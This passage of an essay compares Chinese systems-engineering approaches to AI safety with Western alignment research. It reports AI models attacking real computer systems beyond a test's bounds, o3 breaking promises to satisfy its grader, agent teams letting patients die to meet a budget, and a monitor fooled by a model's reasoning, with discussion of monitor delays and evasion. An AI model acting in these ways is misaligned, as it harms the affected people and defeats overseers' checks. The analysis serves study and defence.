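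The two framings differ most in the rows on success. An engineer can watch a control room for a year and count the accidents. An alignment researcher also wants to know what the system would do in situations that haven't happened yet, including ones where it could behave badly without being caught. That is much harder to measure, and it matters more as systems become more capable.

The two views of the human are easier to reconcile. The human-machine-environment framing deals well with an operator who is wrong about whether a valve is open. It is less helpful for working out what the people who depend on the plant want from it, because no instrument shows that.

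### Tests with an open connection

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left the models with internet access.

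Over the next six weeks, Anthropic's explanation moved from close to a human-machine-environment reading towards an agent-centred one. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave both operational and alignment causes. In September, Anthropic published a long assessment of the models' behaviour, which also disclosed a fourth incident.

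An analysis using Liu Wei's headings of people, machine, environment and combinations would find several problems. Two companies had failed to check a connection that both should have checked. A false statement in the instructions made later signs of the real world look like part of the exercise. One fictional target had the same name as a real company, and some models couldn't reach the target they were supposed to attack.

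The remedies follow directly, and Anthropic now asks its testing partners to adopt most of them. Testers should confirm before each test that the environment is sealed and the task has a solution, monitor the test while it runs, and phrase limits as instructions. If someone leaves the connection open, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still makes sense. An American system safety engineer would probably give the same advice, so none of this is peculiar to the Chinese discipline.

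The models behaved differently in similar situations, which is evidence that they also mattered. One recognised that its target was real but assumed that the target was part of the exercise, and carried on. Another, Claude Mythos 5, kept concluding that it was in a simulation. The third stopped when it realised that its target was real, although it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns. When researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that Mythos 5 was acting in the real world, it still behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic calls the models' two faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

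Anthropic then tested several models in a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The surroundings were much the same, so the difference must come largely from the models. The exact percentages are less reliable than that conclusion, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models could correctly conclude that they were in a simulation.

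Either framing alone would have left a danger in place. Anthropic believes that a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents, and an engineer who judged only by results might have closed the connection and done nothing more. But Mythos 5 would have been just as reckless the next time someone left a connection open. An alignment researcher who only improved the model would still have had a system that caused severe harm in about a third of the simulated runs, far too often to trust it with an open connection.

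Anthropic's training decisions also contributed to the model's fault. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on early exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now says that removing the exercises was a mistake. A Chinese factory inspector would classify that decision as a management problem. The explanation should include the decision as well as the model's bad disposition.

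One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. This failed interaction is hard to place in the 1981 discipline, which has seven research areas but no separate one for links between machines.

Anthropic was investigating its own products, which is a reason for caution. But the July explanation was more favourable to the models, so the later admission is more credible than another defence would have been. The company has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

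### A model that learns to please its grader

Developers train many AI systems with a grader, an automated process that scores each answer. They hope the system will learn to do what the grader was meant to reward, but it might learn to seek high scores instead. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell from watching the system which it has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell by changing what the system believes about its grader.

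They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. They wrote thousands of false documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty. They trained one copy on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same task, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but could finish only by breaking the promise.

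| | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers put the grader's preference in documents rather than in the instructions, where the model might have recognised a test. The documents also described the developers' conflicting preference, because a model that had read only about the grader might have assumed that the developers wanted the same thing. The late version mostly followed the grader's preference.

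Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence on the model's choices grew during training, while results for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and European law, changed little. This makes it less likely that the later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents. But the trend comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked. The figures are not estimates of how often a released product breaks promises.

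The finding calls into question an assumption that engineers routinely rely on, that a part will behave the same way once installed as it did on the test bench. A steel strut bends the same amount under a given load in a laboratory or a wing, but the late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time under one belief about the grader and 13% under the other. A designer who needed a safety score for the model to put into the 1981 discipline's weighted sum couldn't use either number without knowing what the model would believe in service.

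In a similar case from engineering, American regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust during the test. People had written that deception into the software, but Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that training can produce behaviour that similarly depends on the examiner without anyone intending it.

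The human-machine-environment framing suits the case well in one respect, because the machine's behaviour depends on its surroundings. But the discipline's idea of environment doesn't include a machine's belief about who is assessing its work. Its engineers know that people behave better when someone is watching, so they could apply to machines the precautions they already take with people, such as collecting records from ordinary use and making unannounced checks.

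That would help, but Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that runs during everyday use as another kind of grader. A system that seeks approval may behave well where it expects monitoring and badly elsewhere. Constant monitoring may be enough for a machine bolted to a factory floor, but it is less reassuring for an agent that can move between thousands of computers.

Alignment researchers recognise this danger more readily, since it is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. They would measure the model's sensitivity to its grader throughout training, correct graders that reward the wrong thing, and look for training methods that change the model's goals. But their tests have the same weakness as the engineer's test bench, because a model that optimises for good marks will also do so on alignment tests.

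The case also shows that the simple agent-centred account needs revising. Russell expected the danger to come from objectives that people gave machines, but nobody gave o3 the objective of satisfying its grader. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that may appear on one kind of task and not on another, which fits poorly with the idea of a machine with a single fixed goal.

The off-switch result is weaker too, because it assumes the robot wants what is good for its owner. A robot that wanted approval might also wait for permission to throw out the box, but it would describe the contents in whatever way was most likely to get a yes.

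### Nine agents and a hospital budget

The agent-centred framing has the most trouble when there are several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single Claude model with a team of nine copies of it, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. Both were asked to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

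Nobody could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents would sacrifice. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445. Keeping to the budget meant treating no more than 14, so at least half of the patients with sepsis would die.

The teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' software did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for two other models, and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A developer therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

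Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for when bystanders each expect someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Controlling for these three behaviours removed about 84% of the single agent's advantage. The explanation worked less well for news articles, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. Another AI model assessed the behaviours. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but it had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its assessments.

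An alignment researcher who tested one agent at a time could easily miss all this, because the single agent behaved much better. Russell allows the word "agent" to cover a corporation, so one could treat the whole team as an agent with the wrong objective. That describes the result correctly but doesn't help identify what to change, since all nine members were the same model.

More training in good behaviour might not help either. The programmers in the sepsis teams did harm by keeping to their assigned subtasks, which is usually what a developer wants. In Anthropic's incidents, the models did harm by going beyond the limits of an exercise. Training agents to be more cautious about their limits might worsen the problem in the sepsis teams, and training them to be bolder would worsen the one in Anthropic's incidents.

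The sepsis team's problem would be familiar to a systems engineer. The project manager had divided the job into eight parts and each programmer looked after one, but nobody looked after the whole. In the Chinese missile programme, the chief designer had that responsibility. The most reliable remedy Srinivasan and colleagues tried was similar. They had the manager set out the safety requirements in a document and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change anyone's code. Group chats and mutual reviews were unreliable, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

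The resemblance doesn't show Chinese influence. Srinivasan and colleagues cite the bystander studies and a sociologist's account of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and any large engineering project needs someone to answer for the whole. The 1981 discipline would also have to be extended to cover this case, because the team consisted entirely of machines of the same kind.

Both framings are useful here. The safety lead worked because the model behaved fairly well once it had responsibility for the whole, and a model that optimized only for a grader's approval might have used the same authority to hide the failures. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other developers would have to check whether a safety lead works as well with theirs. Even the best team could only choose between the budget and the patients, a conflict that a good systems engineer would have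 taken back to the hospital before anyone wrote code.

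## Is the difference Chinese, and did the tradition cause it?

Western thinking on AI safety includes a systems view, which contradicts a simple historical explanation for the contrast between the two framings. According to that explanation, Chinese authors look at whole systems because Qian and his colleagues taught Chinese engineers to do so, and Western authors look at the single agent because they had no such teachers. Besides assuming that the West lacks a systems view, the explanation assumes that Chinese and Western attitudes to AI differ and that the engineering tradition caused the difference. Those two assumptions are harder to check.

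### An American school of system safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known figure in system safety, the engineering school that treats accidents as failures to control interactions, not only as failures of parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to switch off the engines when sensors on the legs detected the landing. The sensors also gave a false signal whenever the legs unfolded. This was normal, but the software's requirements didn't include it. Every part worked as specified, and the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

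Another of their examples could have come from the 1981 discipline. Pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator at the University of Graz, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. An aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator didn't reproduce this dip, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The best solution was to change the software rather than strengthen the pedals or retrain the pilots.

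American system safety and Chinese systems engineering also have similar origins. Leveson and Thomas trace the first engineering uses of system theory to the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s, and their suggested reading includes a 1956 introduction to cybernetics. Qian worked on missiles and feedback in the same period.

### A hazard analysis, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding accidents before they happen. Suppose a hospital uses AI to screen breast scans. The AI flags suspicious scans as urgent, and a radiologist looks at those and decides which patients to call back. The other patients get a letter saying that all is well.

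The analysts begin with the losses the hospital can't accept, such as a patient dying of a treatable cancer. They then identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that a patient whose scan shows signs of cancer waits more than two weeks for follow-up. "The AI misses a tumour" would be a poor choice because it describes the failure of one part, and analysts who started there could overlook a tumour that the AI found but a clerk forgot about. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that every patient whose scan shows signs of cancer must have follow-up within two weeks.

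Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run down and feedback runs up. The hospital's managers are at the top and decide how many radiologists to employ and how sensitive the AI should be. The radiologists decide whom to call back, and the AI decides which scans they see. Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a mistake. In this hospital, nobody tells the managers when a patient who received an all-clear letter turns out to have cancer a year later, so the diagram would have no feedback arrow for the AI's worst errors.

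The analysts then consider how each command could cause a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways and say there are no others. The table applies them to the AI's urgent flag.

| How the command causes a hazard | Example |
|---|---|
| The AI doesn't give it | A scan that shows a tumour gets no flag |
| The AI gives it | Flags on hundreds of healthy scans delay the radiologist |
| The AI gives it at the wrong time | The flag appears after the radiologist has finished the day's list |
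| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The flag disappears when a clerk opens the file, before a radiologist has seen the scan |

These are called unsafe control actions, and people can commit them too. A radiologist might fail to call back a patient whose scan the AI had correctly flagged.

In the last step, the analysts look for scenarios that explain why this would happen. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies STPA to doctors who diagnose with the help of AI, and lists reasons such as incomplete feedback, misleading explanations and excessive trust in the machine. The radiologist might have ignored the flag because 19 of the last 20 were false alarms, or because the AI had highlighted a harmless spot next to the tumour. Each scenario suggests its own remedy. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains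 that engineers may add a new controller, such as an automatic warning, but must then repeat the analysis because the warning could also come too late. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses STPA on a robot that assists with breast scans.

### A constraint and a score

A safety constraint works differently from the 1981 discipline's weighted sum. Suppose the hospital has to choose between a highly sensitive AI, which wrongly flags so many scans that the radiologists fall behind, and a less sensitive AI with an alarm that sounds when nobody has opened a flagged scan for ten days. The second arrangement costs more to run. The figures are invented.

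| | Sensitive AI | Less sensitive AI with alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the AI flags | 95% | 90% |
| Correct flags that radiologists act on in time | 80% | 99% |
| Cancers with follow-up in time | 76% | 89% |
| Economy, from 0 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Score with weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for economy | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The sensitive AI does better when tested alone, and the arrangement that uses it also gets the higher weighted score. But that arrangement leaves 24% of the patients with cancer without timely follow-up, compared with 11% under the other.

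Neither arrangement meets the constraint. A weighted score always produces a winner, however bad the candidates are, but when no candidate meets a constraint, the designers have to go back and find out what happened to the remaining 11%. Most of them are patients whose tumours the AI never flagged, so the hospital might ask radiologists to read some of the unflagged scans as well.

However, no hospital will get the figure down to zero, and somebody has to decide when to stop spending money on it. The weighted sum was meant to handle that kind of trade-off. STPA, a worst-case method, doesn't help much here. Analysts can rank hazards by the losses they lead to, but the method doesn't estimate how likely each hazard is.

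### From aircraft to AI

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has been applying Leveson's ideas to AI since at least 2020. In a paper from that year, Deborah Raji and Dobbe discuss software that predicts crime. Even if its developers remove every measurable bias from the model, police who still patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily will make more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next model. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe draws the general lesson from Leveson that highly reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. He also objects to relying on a single objective function, because training a model to maximise one number can make a dangerous output less likely but can't rule it out.

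The early applications had a serious gap. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey, found that every study treated a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis. An analyst could therefore describe what happens when the scan reader misses a tumour, but not what the AI had learned that caused the miss. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) partly filled the gap by analysing how people build a medical model. It treated the data scientist as a controller and found twelve unsafe control actions, some of which came from making decisions without a clinician.

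*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is the most combative recent work. (AUC measures how well a model tells two kinds of case apart.) It argues that alignment, robustness and good benchmark results are properties of a component, and that they are needed for safety but don't establish it. The hospital example supports this argument, since the AI with the better test result produced the worse service.

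Kroll and colleagues go too far when they reject all questions about risk "from AI", since Anthropic's simulations showed how much the model itself can matter. One of their examples also supports the alignment researchers. An American healthcare model used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spent less on care than others who were equally ill, so the model underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues classify this as a failure to perceive risk, but the model also had the wrong objective, which is the problem Russell warns about.

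Two other groups have applied system safety directly to loss of control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list ways a control loop containing AI can fail, and test the list on an imagined intelligence agency that monitors chats. They say their framework doesn't try to address alignment, and that nobody yet knows whether it would work for artificial general intelligence.

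Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyse a typical AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They reconstructed its safeguards from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and others. One unsafe control action they identify is the safety team shutting the agent down too late. This could happen even if no equipment fails, because the warning is waiting in a queue or the team needs someone's approval. They also question a 30-minute delay in monitoring, during which an agent that changed the code once a minute could make 30 changes.

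Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. In the first, they read the companies' published safety policies as if they were the design of a machine, and found a named controller with authority to expand an agent's deployment but none with authority to cut it back. The second method comes from Erik Hollnagel, whose work Xu and Gao also use, and shows how good safeguards can become less effective through ordinary use. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code tends to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The agent's code also gradually fills the codebase and becomes the standard by which people judge new code.

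Hollnagel's method assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. They also relied on public documents, so they can't say which of these weaknesses exist in any real company. Even so, their systems analysis of loss of control is more thorough than Liu Wei's four headings or TC260's table of risks.

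### A minority view, in both places

Western specialists in system safety often complain that the rest of the field ignores them. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticises the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, for concentrating on technical remedies. The report does recommend system safety, but not in its executive summary. Dobbe has a reason to stress the neglect, because he wants to build up system safety as a discipline, but the complaint is probably fair. The report isn't purely Western, though, since its contributors include the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi.

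Chinese engineers read Leveson. *An Overview of Safety Analysis for Complex Engineering Systems* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for rockets, nuclear plants, high-speed trains and other large systems. Early on, it cites Leveson's main book, Hollnagel, and the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. It also cites a study that compares Leveson's accident model with two others by applying all three to a chemical explosion.

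Wang and colleagues' table of risks sorts the causes of accidents into environmental factors, human factors and faults inside the system. For a rocket, these include lightning, operating mistakes and a badly designed engine. Wang and colleagues could easily have found these three kinds of cause in the foreign literature they cite, although the table on its own might look like the work of Long's followers.

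### What people in China and America want from AI

Chinese and Western attitudes to AI could still differ, even if engineers everywhere read the same books. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports two online surveys that tested this. The first, with 373 participants, was about people and their surroundings in general. Participants chose one of seven pictures with arrows of different sizes between a person and the environment, from 1 (the environment should strongly influence the person) to 7 (the reverse). European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62.

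In the main survey, each participant read about one of six imagined AI systems, such as one that manages a home or protects wildlife, and described the ideal version. They rated how important it was to have control over it and to feel connected with it. They also made nine choices between a passive AI and a more active one, for example one with autonomy or emotions. The last column of the table gives the effect size, the share of the variation in the answers that group differences account for.

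| | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control, 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection, 1 to 5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preference for an active AI, 1 to 2 | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

Some of the differences are large. About 82% of the Chinese participants wanted an AI with feelings and emotions, compared with 24% of the European Americans, and 76% wanted an AI with autonomy, compared with 28%.

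The difference over control is much smaller, at about half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would value control more than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The result for control also counts against the historical explanation. Both Qian and Chinese regulators have insisted on human control. If popular attitudes shaped expert writing, one would expect Chinese experts to care less about control than Americans do. Zeng Yi's super co-alignment fits the survey better, because it calls for people and AI to adapt to each other. But the Chinese participants did not reject control. Their average rating for it was 3.72, well above the middle of the scale and close to their rating for connection.

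Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were fairly small and differed in more than culture. In the main survey, the Chinese participants were on average nine years younger than the European Americans, and 70% of them were men, compared with 46%. The groups' answers still differed after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI. About a third of the Chinese participants failed the attention checks, compared with a tenth of the European Americans, but including them didn't change the results. The measures were new, and nobody knows whether the answers predict how people treat a real AI.

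For the question of AI safety, the main limitation is that the participants were members of the public describing an AI they would like to have, which is a different task from an engineer's investigation of accidents. Someone who wants a warm and spontaneous AI at home might still insist on a strict off switch in a power station. Experts also have years of professional training and read foreign journals, either of which could outweigh a difference of half a standard deviation.

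Even if experts differed in the same way, that wouldn't show that Qian's systems engineering was the cause. Ge and colleagues explain their results by two ideas of the self. European Americans tend to see a person as separate from the surroundings and acting on them, while Chinese people tend to see a person as connected with them. Ge and colleagues link the connected view to philosophical traditions far older than the 1978 article. If those traditions explain why some Chinese authors think about AI in terms of relationships, Qian may have had little to do with it, and the traditions may have influenced him too.

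### Other possible causes

Borrowing from abroad explains much of the writing. Xu and Gao draw on Western cognitive engineering, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues took their account of the treacherous turn from Bostrom, so Chinese authors imported both the systems framing and the agent-centred one. If a national tradition made people think in systems, it should have made the agent-centred framing harder to accept, but leading computer scientists in Beijing adopted that framing readily.

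Nuclear power is a good test of borrowing, because a reactor's control room raises the same questions about operator, equipment and working conditions as a cockpit. *Development of the Nuclear Power Human Factors Engineering Field* (2002), from the government's Nuclear Safety Centre in Beijing, has 22 references, including American guidelines for control rooms, guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Soviet account of Chernobyl and Rasmussen's theory of how operators think. None of them is to work by Qian or Long. This is only one paper, and people don't always cite what influenced them, but it shows that Chinese engineers could work on the whole problem of people and machines using foreign sources and Chinese nuclear research.

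The same paper supports the explanation that the difference comes from industrial safety regulation. It cites a 1992 Chinese standard for control rooms, and four of its references come from a Chinese scientific meeting in 2000 on the safety of complex sociotechnical systems. Regulators need to know who did what, with which equipment and under what conditions, so their work encourages them to consider more than the machine. Regulation would also explain why Wu, Wang and Shi, at a school of safety engineering in Changsha, discuss AI in terms of hazards and responsibility. It doesn't explain Liu Wei's interest in values and scheming, which factory inspectors don't need to consider.

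The state's concern with stability explains the policy documents better than the tradition does. An engineer whose starting point was cockpit design would probably have put tired operators near the top of a list of AI risks. TC260's list includes propaganda, illegal content and upheaval in the social order, as one would expect from officials worried about public order. This concern also explains why the frameworks became broader as AI spread through society, but it has much less to do with research on how drivers take back control of a car.

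Marxist dialectics could also have encouraged systems language, but Chinese university students have to study it, so nearly everyone in the debate has been taught it. It therefore can't explain why Huang Tiejun's group writes about the motives of machines while the safety engineers in Changsha write about training, trust and responsibility. A shared national culture can't explain this either. Both might still help explain why the average Chinese text differs from the average Western one, if it does.

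In the texts discussed so far, the author's profession best predicts the framing. Human factors researchers look at how people and machines combine, while computer scientists look at the model. The pattern is much the same in the West, where system safety specialists criticise alignment researchers for looking only at the component rather than the whole system.

Training is part of the reason, and professional interest probably is too. If accidents come from the way people and machines combine, AI companies need to hire human factors researchers. Xu and Gao have called for a new research agenda for their field, and Wu, Wang and Shi want universities to set up new disciplines. Alignment researchers benefit when people believe that the danger is in the model. These interests don't make either group wrong about where the danger comes from.

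Profession and tradition partly overlap as explanations, because the tradition could have worked through the profession. Long gave Chinese engineers a conference, a committee and a name for their work, and these may have attracted people who would otherwise have studied something else. In that case, the tradition would have had an influence even where nobody uses the seven research areas. But that influence can't account for Xu, who came to AI through Boeing, or for the nuclear engineers.

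### Was Qian a founder of Chinese AI?

Historians also disagree about Qian's place in the history of Chinese AI. Chinese textbooks have begun to treat his cybernetics as a distinct part of that history, according to *Between the Human and the Machinic*, a chapter on Qian and AI published by Urbanomic. The textbooks include his later work on "somatic science" (人体科学), which the chapter calls pseudoscience. The chapter warns against assuming either that China has its own separate history of AI or that Qian is important in it.

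The main risk in looking back for a founder is taking Qian's ideas out of context. For example, Qian translated "virtual reality" as *lingjing* (灵境), roughly "spirit realm". *Between the Human and the Machinic* treats the term as part of his theory of a giant system for managing society, but modern readers may see it as a charming anticipation of today's technology. On this reading, Qian's lasting importance is as an engineer of systems that govern society and the state.

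The dispute affects how reliable the test of texts is. If textbooks present Qian as a founder of Chinese AI, students will learn to cite him as one. Citations would then become more common even if nobody used his methods, and a later historian could mistake them for evidence of a living tradition. Liu Wei, who quotes Qian but overlooks metasynthesis, may already be an example of this.

However, there is a serious case for continuity that doesn't depend on textbooks. Chen and Lu cited both Qian and his co-author Dai Ruwei in 1995, decades before the current textbooks. The government's 2017 plan supported similar research, and Sun was still trying to rebuild metasynthesis in 2026. All of this work aimed to help people and computers think better together.

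But this continuity is mainly in ideas about how to build intelligent systems. An engineer can inherit a plan for combining people and machines without inheriting a theory of how that might go wrong. Chen and Lu did want their system to keep working when the person made mistakes, which is a step towards such a theory, but they said much less about a machine that might work against the person. So Qian can be part of the history of Chinese AI without being the source of Chinese thinking about its risks.

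### How to find out

An experiment could separate the effect of nationality from that of profession. Researchers would give human factors engineers and machine-learning researchers in China and the United States the same accident report, such as Anthropic's account of its models entering real computer systems. Each participant would list the causes and propose remedies. Independent readers who didn't know who had written the answers would count the listed causes that lay outside the model.

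If the human factors engineers in both countries mostly blamed the surroundings and the machine-learning researchers in both mostly blamed the model, profession would be the better explanation. If the Chinese participants in both professions blamed the surroundings more than their American colleagues did, a national factor would be part of the explanation. To test whether that factor was the 1981 discipline, the researchers could also compare Chinese engineers trained in it with Chinese engineers of the same age trained in ordinary ergonomics.

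Comparisons with other countries would help separate the national causes. Vietnamese students also study Marxism, but Qian didn't train their engineers. Japan has strong industrial safety rules and, according to Ge and colleagues, East Asian ideas of a connected self, but no Marxist state. If Vietnamese writing on AI safety resembled Chinese writing and Japanese writing didn't, Marxism or one-party rule would look more important than culture. If both resembled Chinese writing, the case for Qian's influence would be weaker. Any comparison would have to account for how much each country had borrowed from China.

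For the policy documents, the best evidence would be the drafts. An early version of TC260's framework might contain a note that a heading came from an American standard, an instruction from the internet regulator or a lecture on Qian. Meeting minutes would show who proposed each risk and who objected. The drafting committees are unlikely to publish them soon, but most of the drafters are still working, and a historian could ask them what they had been reading.
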